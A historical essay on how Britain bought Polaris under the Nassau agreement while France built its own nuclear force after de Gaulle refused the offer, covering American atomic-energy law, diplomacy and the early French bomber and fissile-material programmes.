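# The French and British Paths to a Nuclear Force: Independence, Purchase and Secret American Help

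## How Britain and France became nuclear powers by 1962

Britain and France are the two American allies in Europe with their own nuclear weapons. Britain exploded its first atomic bomb on 3 October 1952, and France followed on 13 February 1960. According to Martins, in *Deterrence*, both governments wanted a second centre of decision in the West that could act against a Soviet attack if the United States did not.

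British and French methods diverged in December 1962, when President Kennedy agreed to sell Britain Polaris, a submarine-launched missile, and offered France similar terms. Britain bought the missiles and fitted them with British warheads in British submarines (the purchase path). President de Gaulle refused, and France designed and built its warheads, missiles, aircraft and submarines at home (the national path). The French call the result the *force de frappe*, or strike force. American governments at first obstructed it and then, from the early 1970s, secretly helped it. Countries without frontier AI (the most capable AI models of the day, made by a few mostly American companies) now face a similar choice between buying from the leader and building at home.

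### The parts of a nuclear force

A nuclear force has four parts, and a country need not get them all in the same way. Fissile material is the explosive. It can be plutonium or uranium with a high share of the isotope uranium-235. Plutonium forms in a reactor, and a chemical plant then extracts it from the spent fuel. Producing the uranium takes a large enrichment plant. The warhead is the device that makes this material explode, and designers in this period relied on test explosions to know that it worked. The delivery system, which can be a bomber, a land-based missile or a submarine with missiles aboard, carries the warhead to its target. Command is the power to order a launch.

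A country can have nuclear missiles without having sole command of them. In 1958 the United States agreed to supply Britain with intermediate-range missiles, but under the terms published by the UK Foreign Office (1958), any launch required a joint decision by the two governments, so Britain could block a launch but not order one alone.

Nuclear warheads come in two types. A fission bomb gets its energy from splitting heavy nuclei. It needs more than a critical mass, the smallest amount of material that sustains a chain reaction, but each piece must stay below that amount until firing, which limits the bomb's size. A thermonuclear bomb, or hydrogen bomb, uses a fission explosion to set off the fusion of light hydrogen isotopes. Fusion fuel has no critical mass, so this limit does not apply to it. A committee print of the US Congress from about 1950 repeated an estimate that a hydrogen bomb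 might release a thousand times the energy of a fission bomb. A thermonuclear warhead also gives far more explosive power for its weight, which is more useful for a missile force.

One missile can also carry several warheads. Multiple re-entry vehicles (MRV) all fall around one target, while multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRV) each go to their own target. MIRV is much harder to engineer because the warheads must be aimed and released one at a time. Penetration aids are decoys and chaff (strips that confuse radar) that travel with the warheads and help them get past missile defences. Neither European force had any of these technologies in 1962, but both had to consider them once the Soviet Union began to build missile defences.

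### American law and the opening to Britain

British scientists had worked on the wartime American bomb, but in 1946 Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, or McMahon Act, which prohibited sharing nuclear information even with allies. British governments spent the 1950s asking for the exchange to resume.

The law's central category is Restricted Data. The US Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* defines it, following the 1954 version of the Act, as all information on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy, except what the government has declassified. Such information is secret from the moment it exists, without any official having to classify it.

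On 2 July 1958 Congress amended the Act to create two levels of military exchange, set out in the U.S. Code's *Access to Restricted Data* and the sections after it. At the lower level, an ally could receive the data it needed to make defence plans, train its forces, assess enemy capabilities and develop delivery systems compatible with atomic weapons. The higher level covered data on the weapons themselves. An ally could receive this data only if it had already "made substantial progress in the development of atomic weapons" and needed the data to improve its own weapon design, development or fabrication. The text of the Act on GovInfo puts the same conditions on transfers of nuclear material for use in weapons.

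At both levels the president also had to determine that the exchange would promote American security without unreasonable risk, and the ally had to be contributing materially to the common defence. A formal agreement then had to go before Congress, which could reject it.

The "substantial progress" test, which was meant to slow the spread of nuclear weapons, allowed Washington to improve an ally's bomb but never to provide its first one. A country that wanted American help with warheads therefore had to make substantial progress without it first.

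Britain qualified at once because it had been testing fission bombs since 1952 and had gone on to hydrogen bombs. The two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement on 3 July 1958, one day after the amendment, and it came into force on 4 August. The preamble, in the United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement for co-operation on the uses of atomic energy* (1959), states that both countries had made substantial progress. By 19 August, American officials were recommending a first exchange on weapons research, design and fabrication, according to the Atomic Energy Commission's *Letter From Acting AEC Chairman to Eisenhower*.

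Under the 1958 agreement, Britain and the United States would exchange classified information on atomic weapons whenever the country holding it judged that sharing it would improve the other's designs. An American company would also sell Britain one complete submarine nuclear propulsion plant, with the information needed to design, manufacture and operate it and enough uranium fuel for ten years.

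The limits are just as important for what came later. Neither country could transfer an actual weapon to the other, and each could use what it received only for defence plans in their mutual interest. Neither could pass the other's secrets to a third country without permission, so Britain was not free to teach the French what it had learned from the Americans.

The agreement had no general expiry date, but either side could end the information exchange on one year's notice after ten years, and then at five-year intervals. Later amendments set end dates for transfers of nuclear material and equipment. The two governments removed the last of these dates in July 2024, according to IPFM's *The United States and the United Kingdom amend the Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024). In *USA* (2025), a written answer to Parliament, the British defence minister Pollard called the agreement "enduring in its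 entirety".

In practice, American help depended on Britain having something to offer. According to *UK Nuclear Defence Policy and Weapons Plan 1987* (2024), a British government paper, the Americans withdrew support on all but basic technology when Britain stopped testing in the 1960s. They restored the exchange in full only after Britain resumed testing and its designers had shown what they could do alone.

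### The French programme and the closed door

France started with less than Britain and faced American suspicion. In April 1945 an American-British unit seized German nuclear scientists and an experimental reactor in a part of Germany that French troops were about to control. According to Richelson's *U.S. Intelligence and the French Nuclear Weapons Program* (2006), one motive was to keep such expertise out of French hands. De Gaulle's provisional government founded the French atomic energy commission, the CEA, in October 1945. Several of its leading scientists had worked on the wartime nuclear project in Canada, and Washington let them bring home only what they had worked on themselves.

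Many people take the French bomb for de Gaulle's creation. The historian Yannick Pincé disputes this in Diploweb's *Entretien. Quelle est l'histoire de la dissuasion nucléaire française ?* (2026) and credits the Fourth Republic, the parliamentary regime that governed France from 1946 to 1958. Pincé picks out three dates:

- 1952: the first five-year plan for atomic energy. It provided for plutonium production at Marcoule in southern France, in reactors that French engineers built to run on natural uranium, so that France could get bomb material without first building an enrichment plant.
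- 1954: the decisions of Prime Minister Pierre Mendès France, which moved the programme towards a weapon.
- 1956: the decisions of Prime Minister Guy Mollet, just after the Suez crisis, in which Britain and France had to withdraw their troops from Egypt. Mollet asked for a nuclear test site and ordered the prototype of the Mirage IV, the first French nuclear bomber.

The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *French Nuclear Program* (2017) describes a 1956 memorandum that committed the CEA and the defence ministry to an eventual test. The first Marcoule reactor started up the same year, and two much larger ones followed in 1958 and 1959.

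Richelson puts the French decision later, after Mollet's government fell in 1957. Mollet had given assurances that France would not seek nuclear weapons if an early disarmament agreement came about, and American intelligence reported growing pressure for a bomb only after that. The French dating is better, because France had already decided most of the question when it ordered a nuclear bomber and a test site, despite what it told its allies.

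When de Gaulle returned to power in June 1958, France was already developing a bomb. On 5 July the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, met him in Paris, two days after signing the agreement with Britain. According to the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1958), Dulles offered to train French forces in the use of nuclear weapons and adapt French equipment to deliver them. He said that in a major attack, NATO's weapons would be available at once, without a further political decision in Washington. He also spoke of helping with nuclear propulsion for French submarines.

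De Gaulle replied that France would certainly have atomic bombs, though it might take 25 years to build up a significant force. He would accept American weapons on French soil if France controlled their custody and use, with American participation. He said the proposal had "little interest" if the order to fire had to come from the Americans or from NATO's supreme commander in Europe.

De Gaulle (1958), in *Lettre et mémorandum du général de Gaulle au général Eisenhower*, called on 17 September for a reform of NATO and proposed a political and strategic directorate of the United States, Britain and France. The memorandum went to President Eisenhower and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan. De Gaulle wrote again in May 1959. Dillon, in *Memorandum From Acting Secretary of State Dillon to President Eisenhower*, summarised the French position as three demands: nuclear cooperation with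 a French voice in decisions on the use of nuclear weapons, a common strategy for regions such as Africa, and organised global consultation among the three powers. Dillon wrote that the United States was "unwilling or unable to meet fully these requests".

Congress was part of the reason Washington was "unable" to help France. In July 1959 NATO's secretary general, Paul-Henri Spaak, wrote that he understood that Washington was ready to treat France like Britain in military nuclear matters. The US State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in France* (1959) called this "entirely incorrect" and warned that it could mislead de Gaulle. Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had just reaffirmed its strict reading of the "substantial progress" requirement.

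The first French test took place on 13 February 1960 near Reggane, in the Algerian Sahara. The bomb stood on a tower about 100 metres high and yielded 60 to 70 kilotons, roughly four times the Hiroshima bomb. After a second test, the French asked whether they now qualified for American help with weapon design. According to the US State Department's *Despatch From the Embassy in France to the Department of State* (1960), John McCone, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told them in Paris on 11 April that the statute and the committee's report ruled out concluding that France had made enough progress. McCone also turned down French requests for an American mission to inspect their progress and for help with underground testing, which would have embarrassed Washington in the disarmament talks at Geneva. The French then asked about enriched uranium for weapons, pointing out how costly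 their own enrichment plant would be. McCone promised nothing, though he thought the climate might conceivably change the following year.

France did receive some American nuclear help. The United States had agreed to supply highly enriched uranium for a land-based prototype of a submarine reactor, though Britain was getting an entire propulsion plant. In July 1961 the American and French governments signed a military nuclear agreement. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Agreement for Cooperation for Mutual Defense Purposes with the Republic of France* (1961) contains its text and the hearing on it. Under this agreement, which belonged to the lower level of exchange, France could receive information for planning and training with NATO's weapons, and some non-nuclear parts of weapon systems, but no atomic weapons, parts of the weapons themselves or nuclear material. Kennedy told Congress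 that it was essentially the same as earlier agreements with other NATO allies. Those allies included West Germany, Turkey and Greece, none of which had its own nuclear weapons.

### Britain buys Polaris

By 1960 Britain had warheads and V-bombers to carry them, but the bombers were ageing as a deterrent and needed a missile. Blue Streak, a British ballistic missile, had been in trouble for years over its cost, and Martins dates its cancellation to February 1960, the month of the first French test. Britain arranged instead to buy Skybolt, an American air-launched missile that would keep the V-bombers useful for longer. This made the British force dependent on a weapon that the United States was still developing for its own reasons.

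Kennedy then cancelled Skybolt for American forces because it was over budget and behind schedule. He and Macmillan met at Nassau in the Bahamas from 18 to 21 December 1962, and the American Presidency Project's *Joint Statement Following Discussions With Prime Minister Macmillan* records the options they discussed. Kennedy offered to continue developing Skybolt jointly, with each country paying half of the remaining cost. Macmillan declined because the missile's success and price were both uncertain. Kennedy also suggested Hound Dog, another air-launched missile, which Macmillan declined on technical grounds. They settled on Polaris. The United States would supply the missiles "on a continuing basis", and Britain would build the submarines and provide the warheads.

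The UK Foreign Office's *Polaris Sales Agreement* (1963), signed on 6 April 1963, turned this into a contract. Britain could buy the missiles and their guidance, along with launching, fire-control and navigation equipment, spare parts, training and the use of American test ranges. The missiles would come off the same production lines as the US Navy's and meet the same standards. Britain would pay the common contract price plus 5 per cent towards American research and development spending after 1 January 1963. Each country would make its later improvements to the system available to the other. British firms could have the technical documents they needed to make parts for maintenance, repair and modification, but these did not give them the means to produce a Polaris missile.

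The sale did not cover warhead information or reactor technology, which Britain received under the earlier Mutual Defence Agreement. The British paper of 1987 stresses that the sales agreement "is not an agreement concerned with nuclear matters", and the agreement's text excludes the reactors of American submarines. Britain therefore needed both agreements, and it had qualified for the earlier one, which had a test of substantial progress, through its own warhead programme.

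The Nassau statement gave Britain qualified independence in commanding its Polaris submarines. Britain would assign them to NATO, with targets under NATO's plans, and would use them to defend the alliance "except where H.M.G. may decide that supreme national interests are at stake" (H.M.G. being the British government). The sales agreement made the whole purchase subject to these terms. Britain alone would decide when the exception applied, though only the United States could replace the missiles it fired.

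## The Polaris offer of December 1962 and de Gaulle's refusal

Kennedy wrote to de Gaulle from Nassau on 20 December 1962, offering France Polaris missiles on terms "similar" to Britain's. De Gaulle publicly refused on 14 January 1963, before the two governments had worked out what "similar" would mean. Evidence of what France turned down comes mainly from the Nassau statement, a French ambassador's report of a lunch with Kennedy, and what American officials told the press.

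### What Kennedy offered

The Nassau statement made the missiles part of a plan for NATO. In the text published by the American Presidency Project, Kennedy and Macmillan agreed to start by assigning some existing forces, possibly including British bombers and American strategic weapons, to a NATO nuclear force with NATO's targets. Later, the British Polaris submarines and American forces at least equal to them would be available for a "multilateral" NATO nuclear force. The two leaders said that creating this multilateral force had to be the purpose of supplying Polaris, but they did not say who would command it or decide to fire its weapons. Had France accepted similar terms, it would have put its own submarines into the scheme, with the same exception for supreme national interests.

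American officials said France could not get the same terms as Britain without drastic changes in American law. TIME's *France*, from early January, explained that France would need more help. French warheads weighed 1,543 pounds (700 kilograms), twice the Polaris payload. French designers would almost certainly need American help to make them smaller, and they would also need help designing nuclear submarines. Britain already had both kinds of help under the Mutual Defence Agreement. The missile without a warhead that Kennedy was selling Britain would have been useless to France for years.

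Kennedy explained his thinking to the French ambassador in Washington, Hervé Alphand, on 29 December, over a private lunch on the president's yacht at Palm Beach. Alphand (1962) told the French foreign minister, in *Letter from Hervé Alphand to Maurice Couve de Murville*, that Kennedy wanted to help Britain and France acquire an effective nuclear force, which they could use for the alliance or on their own. Kennedy also wanted to discourage other allies, particularly West Germany, from building one. He called the Nassau proposal an "opening" and hoped that France would discuss it.

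Kennedy went further than the Nassau statement on control. The submarine crews would be entirely French or British. If their country's paramount interests were threatened, they would obey only national orders, and they would not depend on foreign radio systems. Kennedy gave Suez and Kuwait as examples. If France or Britain acted alone in such a place and the Soviet Union threatened it with missiles, that country could decide to use Polaris against Moscow or Kiev rather than submit to blackmail. This was a large concession, since American pressure had helped force both countries out of Suez in 1956.

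Kennedy was much less definite about the multilateral force. He did not know who would command it or who would decide to fire. He wanted it mainly to satisfy the Germans by giving them the impression of "a European finger on the trigger". Alphand replied that no one had ever found such a solution, and that Germany and others would probably try to get their own weapons eventually anyway.

Kennedy also recognised that France was behind Britain, and that no one could say when French industry would produce a thermonuclear warhead for Polaris. Alphand reported no offer of help with the warhead. But he felt that the American position on nuclear cooperation with France, which had always been negative, "could change", and he thought Kennedy very much wanted France to put off any final decision until the two sides had discussed the proposal in depth.

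TIME reported that Charles Bohlen, the American ambassador in Paris, flew to Palm Beach to consult Kennedy and returned in early January to tell de Gaulle in person that there was ample room for negotiation. De Gaulle had by then sent Kennedy a guarded reply. He called the proposal "interesting and important", said the technical details needed close study, and ended with a reminder of France's "national imperatives". When a journalist at his New Year reception told de Gaulle that Kennedy was offering him the missiles, he answered, "Are you really sure?"

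### De Gaulle's reasons

On 9 January the French information minister, Alain Peyrefitte, announced a press conference for the following Monday, promising a "conférence de choc". There, as Steininger (1996) puts it in *Grossbritannien und de Gaulle*, de Gaulle said no three times: to British membership of the Common Market, to the multilateral force and to Polaris.

In *Conférence de presse de Charles De Gaulle*, the recording broadcast by Courrière (1963), de Gaulle started from the principle that France intended to have a national defence of its own ("avoir en propre sa défense nationale"). He accepted that France could not fight a major modern war alone and needed its allies. But he said that alliances have no absolute virtue and that a great people must keep the means of deciding for itself.

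De Gaulle then explained why he thought the American guarantee was no longer enough. While only the United States had nuclear weapons, he argued, its readiness to use them made an invasion of Europe unlikely. Now that the Soviet Union could threaten America's survival, the defence of Europe had become secondary for Washington. He thought the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had made this plain. Nobody, he said, could tell "whether, where, when, how and to what extent" American nuclear weapons would defend Europe. *Political union of Europe* (von Merkatz, 1964) prints this part of the press conference in English.

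Kennedy had objected to a cruder form of this argument at Palm Beach. General Pierre-Marie Gallois, a French advocate of national nuclear forces, had just published articles that cast doubt on American intentions. Kennedy told Alphand that keeping Europe out of Eastern control was a vital American interest and always would be. He added that one could justify an independent French force, though not with Gallois's arguments. De Gaulle's version was harder to answer because he claimed only that no one could be certain whether the United States would abandon Europe, and an American promise could not remove that uncertainty.

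American critics also said that the French force would be tiny beside the American and Soviet ones. De Gaulle agreed about the numbers but replied that even at the outset the French force could kill millions of people in a few seconds, and that this was bound to have some influence on a possible aggressor.

De Gaulle's practical objection to Polaris was that France had neither the submarines to launch the missiles nor the thermonuclear warheads to arm them. This was true, and Kennedy had said much the same to Alphand. De Gaulle also argued that by the time France had both, it would probably have its own missiles, and Polaris would be worth little. This argument is weaker, because Britain's terms came to include later improvements, so a buyer would not have been stuck with the 1962 model.

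De Gaulle objected to the NATO link because putting French weapons into a multilateral force under foreign command would contradict the principle of a national deterrent, whatever the state of French technology. France might keep a theoretical right to take the weapons back, but he asked how it could do so in practice in "the unparalleled moments of nuclear apocalypse". He also argued that the multilateral force would have so many connections and outside constraints that suddenly pulling out one part could paralyse the rest just when it might have to act.

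Kennedy's assurances to Alphand answered some of this. A French crew that took only French orders, through French communications, could have fired without American consent. But the assurances did not address how hard it would be to leave a joint war plan in the middle of a crisis, and Kennedy could not address that while he was unable to say how the joint force would work. Macmillan saw no contradiction. According to Hansard's *Prime Minister and President de Gaulle*, he told the House of Commons that he had explained the British view to de Gaulle: the deterrent was for broad purposes part of the alliance, but every sovereign state kept the right to its ultimate use. Macmillan was satisfied with that right and expected never to need it, but de Gaulle was planning for a time when France would.

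De Gaulle said that the United States had never offered France the kind of help with submarines and missiles that Britain received, and that France had never asked for it. This does not fit the record, since Dulles had raised submarine propulsion in 1958 and French officials had asked McCone about warhead help in 1960.

In private, de Gaulle seems to have had another reason for refusing, which was to protect the French programme. TIME repeated a report in the weekly *Paris-Match* that he had told his ministers France could not accept Polaris and pursue its national effort at the same time. The report is second-hand, but Kennedy's remarks to Alphand make it plausible. Kennedy said that accepting Polaris would not limit France's right to build other nuclear forces with its own resources, but conceded that two such enormous programmes at once would probably strain the French economy too much.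 In practice, buying Polaris would have meant giving up much of the work on French missiles. The Spectator (1963) noted that France, unlike Britain, had no cancelled weapon to replace and so had no reason to overhaul its programme.

### Nassau and the Common Market veto

At the same press conference de Gaulle rejected Britain's application to join the European Economic Community. He answered the question about Britain's application first and the one about Nassau second.

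Most of de Gaulle's answer was about trade and farming. In *Press conference held by General de Gaulle* (1963), he describes Britain as an island that trades with distant countries, buys cheap food overseas and subsidises its farmers. He said this was incompatible with the common prices and tariffs of the Six. He doubted that Britain was ready to change, but said France would raise no obstacle if it ever did so fully.

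Two remarks in this answer pointed towards Nassau, though de Gaulle did not name it. He said that the Six stood together partly because none of them had a special political or military agreement with an outside power. Britain had just made such an agreement with the United States. He also predicted that a community enlarged by Britain and its trading partners would lose its cohesion and end as "a colossal Atlantic community under American dependence and direction". In answer to the next question, he described how Britain had agreed to put its present and future nuclear forces under NATO's American command. His listeners could easily take Nassau as proof of the dependence he had just warned about.

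It is less clear that Nassau caused the veto. On 21 December, the Spectator (1962) already called the French attitude to British entry "seemingly implacable". It said that French farming was unlikely to be the whole reason, and that the real issue was whether Britain would bring its NATO policy, especially on nuclear weapons, closer to de Gaulle's, which would depend largely on Nassau. On this view, Nassau ended whatever chance of entry remained. But the economic dispute was real too. Alphand had complained to Kennedy that British negotiators kept asking for exemptions that would destroy the Community's existing agreements. The evidence best fits the view that de Gaulle was already inclined to refuse and that Nassau gave him his best argument for doing so.

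Macmillan tried to use nuclear help to change de Gaulle's mind. British cabinet papers described in *France was offered deal on Polaris to remove EEC veto* (Macintyre, 1994) show that on 2 January London authorised its ambassador in Paris, Sir Pierson Dixon, to tell the French that Britain would consider nuclear cooperation once the negotiations in Brussels had succeeded. Britain would have shared Polaris technology, but the deal would lapse if the negotiations failed. Dixon feared that de Gaulle "would swallow any bait we offer him without taking the hook". Macmillan would also have needed American permission for the deal.

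France formally ended the negotiations on 28 January, and Macmillan wrote in his diary that "all our policies at home and abroad are in ruins". Kennedy had supported British entry throughout. On 24 January, he said in *The President's News Conference* (Kennedy, 1963) that it was up to the Six to decide whether they wanted a Europe "looking out or looking in".

### Three American policies in five years

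Between 1958 and 1963 the United States tried three policies towards the French bomb. Eisenhower wanted to share enough American weapons with France to reduce its need for its own. Dulles's offer of July 1958 was part of this policy, but it failed because the two sides could not agree on who would give the order to fire. The American embassy in Paris later reported, in the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Embassy in France to the Department of State*, that when Washington and London did not give de Gaulle a share in decisions on the use of nuclear weapons worldwide, he concentrated on ties with Germany, the Common Market and a French nuclear force.

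The idea behind the Nassau offer was already circulating under Eisenhower. The US State Department recorded that Spaak, NATO's secretary general, strongly urged the United States to sell France a limited number of Polaris missiles without warheads, as a gesture that might bring France into a NATO missile programme. Spaak could not guarantee that de Gaulle would accept, but he thought the idea had some chance.

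Kennedy at first chose to leave France to build its force without help. In March 1962 a French mission came to Washington with a list of military technology to buy. The Defense Department was interested, partly because French purchases would reduce the American payments deficit, but the State Department was opposed, and in April Kennedy decided against nuclear assistance. George Ball, the acting secretary of state, had already told the Paris embassy in March to stop discussing the subject. He wrote in his telegram that nuclear relations with France were "at a very low ebb" and that more talk could only make things worse.

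The third policy was to sell France advanced submarines and missiles. American officials had come to believe that France would continue its nuclear program whatever they did, so they had to decide whether they wanted its force inside or outside NATO's plans. By September 1962 Kennedy was in touch with the chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy about help for France, and the administration was considering selling it a nuclear-powered submarine. When Kennedy went to Nassau, the matter was on hold until Congress returned in January.

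### Was the offer serious?

Kennedy probably meant the offer at least partly in earnest, rather than only for show or to spare Macmillan the embarrassment of special treatment. He was already moving towards sales to France before Skybolt forced a decision on Britain. He also gave Alphand detailed assurances on control and sent Bohlen to invite negotiation, which would have been odd steps for a president hoping for a refusal.

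The evidence better supports the view that the offer was meant to draw France back into NATO's military structure. TIME wrote that Washington badly wanted de Gaulle to return the troops and ships he had withdrawn from NATO command, and hoped that Polaris would tempt him. On 7 February Kennedy (1963), in *The President's News Conference*, said that the whole emphasis of Nassau was on strengthening NATO, and that his government thought it unwise to encourage national deterrents. But six weeks earlier he had told Alphand that one of his two aims was to help France acquire an effective nuclear force. The two statements are compatible only if he was willing to help a French force on condition that it belonged to NATO in normal times.

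American diplomats were also promoting the multilateral force more strongly than Kennedy did at Palm Beach. The Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Embassy in Germany to the Department of State* records that Ball, in Bonn after Nassau, stressed to Chancellor Adenauer that the Americans were determined to go ahead with planning it. Yet Kennedy admitted on 7 February that making the force more than a "different facade" of American control would take a good deal of negotiation and imagination. De Gaulle had good reason to suspect that he would be joining a force run by the Americans.

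The offer was sincere but very incomplete. Kennedy was ready to sell missiles and to discuss the rest, including the warhead, the submarine and the command arrangements.

France might have been able to bargain for help with its warheads, because the law was less of an obstacle than American officials suggested in January 1963. Kennedy would have had to find that France met the "substantial progress" test, which McCone had ruled out in 1960, and then get an agreement past Congress. In August 1963 he publicly accepted that France was a nuclear power under the Atomic Energy Act, with no change in the law. There was still a serious risk that Congress would block an agreement, but a determined president could have tried to get one approved.

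In return for this help, France would have had to commit its force to NATO, and de Gaulle gave no sign that he was willing to. On 12 December, a week before Nassau, he had told the American secretary of state, Dean Rusk, that France was developing a national nuclear force, that the alliance was one of individual states, and that "integration is not a good solution", according to *Telegram From Secretary of State Rusk to the Department of State*. A more patient French president might have spent 1963 finding out how far Kennedy would go. There is little evidence that Kennedy would have gone as far as warheads, and it consists mostly of Alphand's impression and Bohlen's general assurance that there was room for negotiation.

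### The second approach, summer 1963

Kennedy tried again when the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union came close to a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. France had not yet tested a hydrogen bomb, so it had more to lose from such a ban than either of its allies. On 14 June Washington instructed Bohlen to tell the French foreign minister, Maurice Couve de Murville, that if France joined a test ban, its needs would have to be taken into account. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* records that Couve found this interesting. Speaking only for himself, Bohlen added that if joining meant France gave up technical advances, he thought the United States would be prepared to discuss how it might help.

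Unlike at Nassau, the United States was now asking France to give up certain tests, and American knowledge could replace what France would have learned from them. De Gaulle still rejected the treaty at a press conference on 29 July.

Kennedy answered on 1 August. According to the Reuter report *U.S. May Offer Nuclear Assistance To France*, in Papers Past, he said categorically that he recognised France as a nuclear power under the Atomic Energy Act. Until then only Britain had received secret information on that basis. He also disclosed that the United States and Britain had asked France how cooperation might develop if there were a test ban, and that the only response had been de Gaulle's press conference.

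This recognition did not commit Kennedy to provide anything. He said that the problem involved the organisation of Western defence as well as the interpretation of the Act. He recalled that the British had placed their bombers and Polaris under NATO and that the French had found "that condition" unsatisfactory, then corrected himself and called it a "proposal". TIME's *Cold War* summed up the American position that month: the United States would pass on nuclear know-how, perhaps including technology that needed no further testing, if France accepted some form of multilateral deterrent, a return to the NATO condition from Nassau.

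Ball, who had written to Kennedy about the proposed offer on 22 July, argued against going further in a second memorandum, *A Further Nuclear Offer to General De Gaulle*, dated 8 August (Ball, 1963). He advised that de Gaulle would accept nuclear help only without political conditions, and that giving it on those terms would endanger American interests in Europe and NATO. France stayed out of the test ban and kept its force out of any multilateral scheme, and an embargo replaced the American offers.

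## How France built warheads, bombers, missiles and submarines

Lyndon Johnson, who became president in November 1963, put the American embargo in writing. On 20 April 1964 his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, sent a top-secret directive to the departments that controlled exports and technical exchanges. The directive, the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 294* (1964), required them to withhold any help with French nuclear warheads or strategic delivery systems that was likely to have a significant effect on "timing, quality or costs", or that would mark the United States as a major supplier. The ban covered sales, joint research, and exchanges between governments or companies, even through third parties. It allowed help for a force on the Nassau terms, which Britain had accepted and de Gaulle had refused.

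Some months later, Rusk told Bundy in *Letter From Secretary of State Rusk to the President's Special Assistant* that the directive only restated existing policy. He thought it also required officials to take "equally great pains" not to deny France things that would not really affect its nuclear force. Officials therefore had to judge each case separately, and they allowed some useful items. According to a White House paper from about May 1964, on the archive site The Black Vault (1964), the government allowed the sale of an advanced Pratt & Whitney jet engine "even though doing so would enhance the French nuclear capability".

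The directive also came late. When Bundy signed it, France had already exploded several bombs, ordered its bombers and begun its first missile submarine. In May 1955 two French ministers had secretly made the CEA, the atomic energy commission, responsible for developing nuclear weapons and allowed the defence ministry to pay for the work through hidden transfers. *France's Nuclear Stance* (Journé, 2011) reports that a second secret agreement, in November 1956, provided for design studies, prototypes and tests. CEA (2025) dates the creation of its weapons division, the Direction des applications militaires (DAM), to 1958. By the end of 1959 the division had five research and production sites.

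### Plutonium and enriched uranium

France made its first bombs from Marcoule's plutonium and mined its own uranium. NonPro Archive's *French Nuclear Weapons Program* (1964) summarises a March 1964 CIA report that put French output at 1,600 tons of uranium metal a year since 1962. The CIA estimated that the three Marcoule reactors produced about 160 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year. A bomb takes several kilograms, so Marcoule could supply a first force of a few dozen bombs without foreign help.

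Enriched uranium was much harder to make. France built a gaseous diffusion plant at Pierrelatte, in southern France, where uranium gas was pumped through porous barriers. Molecules containing uranium-235 are slightly lighter and get through slightly more often, but each barrier makes so little difference that the gas has to pass through a very long series of them. The United States had mastered the process during the war, but McCone had promised the French nothing when they asked for American enriched uranium in 1960.

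American satellites photographed France's gaseous diffusion plant, as Richelson shows, and the State Department investigated whether France might bring other countries into the project. In May 1964, Read reported to Bundy that there was no sign of France seeking German or Italian cooperation, and asked permission to stop the special inquiry (Read, 1964, *NSAM 241 on Report on French Gaseous Diffusion Plant*).

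Pierrelatte took years to produce material for weapons. In *Unfit for purpose*, which draws on French, British, American and Soviet records, Benoît Pelopidas and Sébastien Philippe date the first highly enriched uranium to about three years after a test in November 1964, which would be late 1967. They also found that officials had told de Gaulle that French weapons needed enriched uranium as well as plutonium. In 1966 he learned that this was untrue and complained that they had lied to him.

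Pierrelatte was still useful. Submarine reactors need enriched fuel because they have to be compact, and the first French submarine warhead also used enriched uranium. But France could have had a plutonium bomber force without the plant, so the American refusal to supply uranium did not delay the first part of the *force de frappe*.

### The Mirage IV bomber

France chose a bomber first because it could not yet build a long-range missile. The aircraft maker Dassault received the contract for a prototype in April 1957, a year before Prime Minister Félix Gaillard formally ordered preparations for a nuclear test. Pelopidas and Philippe point out that no one had yet worked out a strategy for using the aircraft. As late as November 1961, after France had ordered 50 of the bombers, the head of the armed forces told the prime minister that none of the service chiefs had made a useful study of which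 weapons the force should have.

The original military plan assumed that France would fight alongside allies. An air force note of April 1959 described a joint attack with the United States and Britain on 20 Soviet cities up to 2,500 kilometres away. If France attacked two of the cities, about 40 bombers would be enough. To attack alone, it would need at least 316, which the air force considered unrealistic. France later built 40 bombs and organised 36 aircraft into nine front-line squadrons, close to what the joint plan required.

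The main technical obstacle was range. In early 1959 Dassault was developing a much larger version, the Mirage IVB, which needed either four engines or two bigger ones from the United States. Pierre Guillaumat, the armed forces minister, cancelled it in August 1959 because of the cost, the engineering risk and the difficulty of getting the engines. France settled for the smaller Mirage IVA, which could not reach its Soviet targets without refuelling in the air and could not get home afterwards.

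The air force first considered having one Mirage refuel another. When that idea failed, General Grimal, the air force's second-in-command, told the French attachés in London and Washington in January 1961 to look for "second choice" tankers. He argued that France could accept serious shortcomings in an aircraft it would use only for a last, desperate strike on Soviet cities. In July 1962 the armed forces minister, Pierre Messmer, asked the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, for tankers, and the United States agreed to sell 12 Boeing KC-135s.

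Kennedy had decided against nuclear assistance to France only three months before Messmer asked for tankers. American officials evidently did not count tankers as nuclear assistance, although France wanted them to refuel its nuclear bomber. The tankers added about 300 miles to the bomber's range, but Pelopidas and Philippe calculate that Moscow was still out of reach.

The aircraft itself contained a good deal of foreign equipment. The radar and computer that measured its speed and drift came from the British company Marconi, its long-range radio from Collins in the United States, and its chaff from Chemring in Britain. A Dassault company built one of the aircraft's electronic jamming systems with an American grant. Gallois, the general who had defended national nuclear forces, said that de Gaulle would not accept American engines for the Mirage IVB. Pelopidas and Philippe find this surprising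 given everything else France bought. The most likely explanation is that France could replace a radio more easily than an engine, but Pelopidas and Philippe offer no document showing that de Gaulle made this distinction.

The bomb was less of an obstacle, though the first version was a stopgap. The DAM wanted a safer design in which the plutonium stayed outside the explosive until shortly before release. It rushed to test this design in April 1961 because of an attempted military coup in Algiers, and the test failed for technical reasons. The DAM therefore based the first bomb, the AN11, on the cruder design it had tested in 1960.

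Paul Bonnet, later the DAM's deputy head, told fellow engineers in *Débat* that this bomb was ready on time in 1963, although it was "de fonctionnalité très discutable" (of very doubtful function). Pelopidas and Philippe date its entry into service to July 1964. A better bomb replaced it between 1965 and 1967. Jean Forestier, the engineer in charge of the Mirage IV programme, said the programme moved quickly because the flight test centre tested the aircraft almost solely as a nuclear bomber from 1959 to 1963. The first armed Mirage IV went on alert in 1964, the year of NSAM 294.

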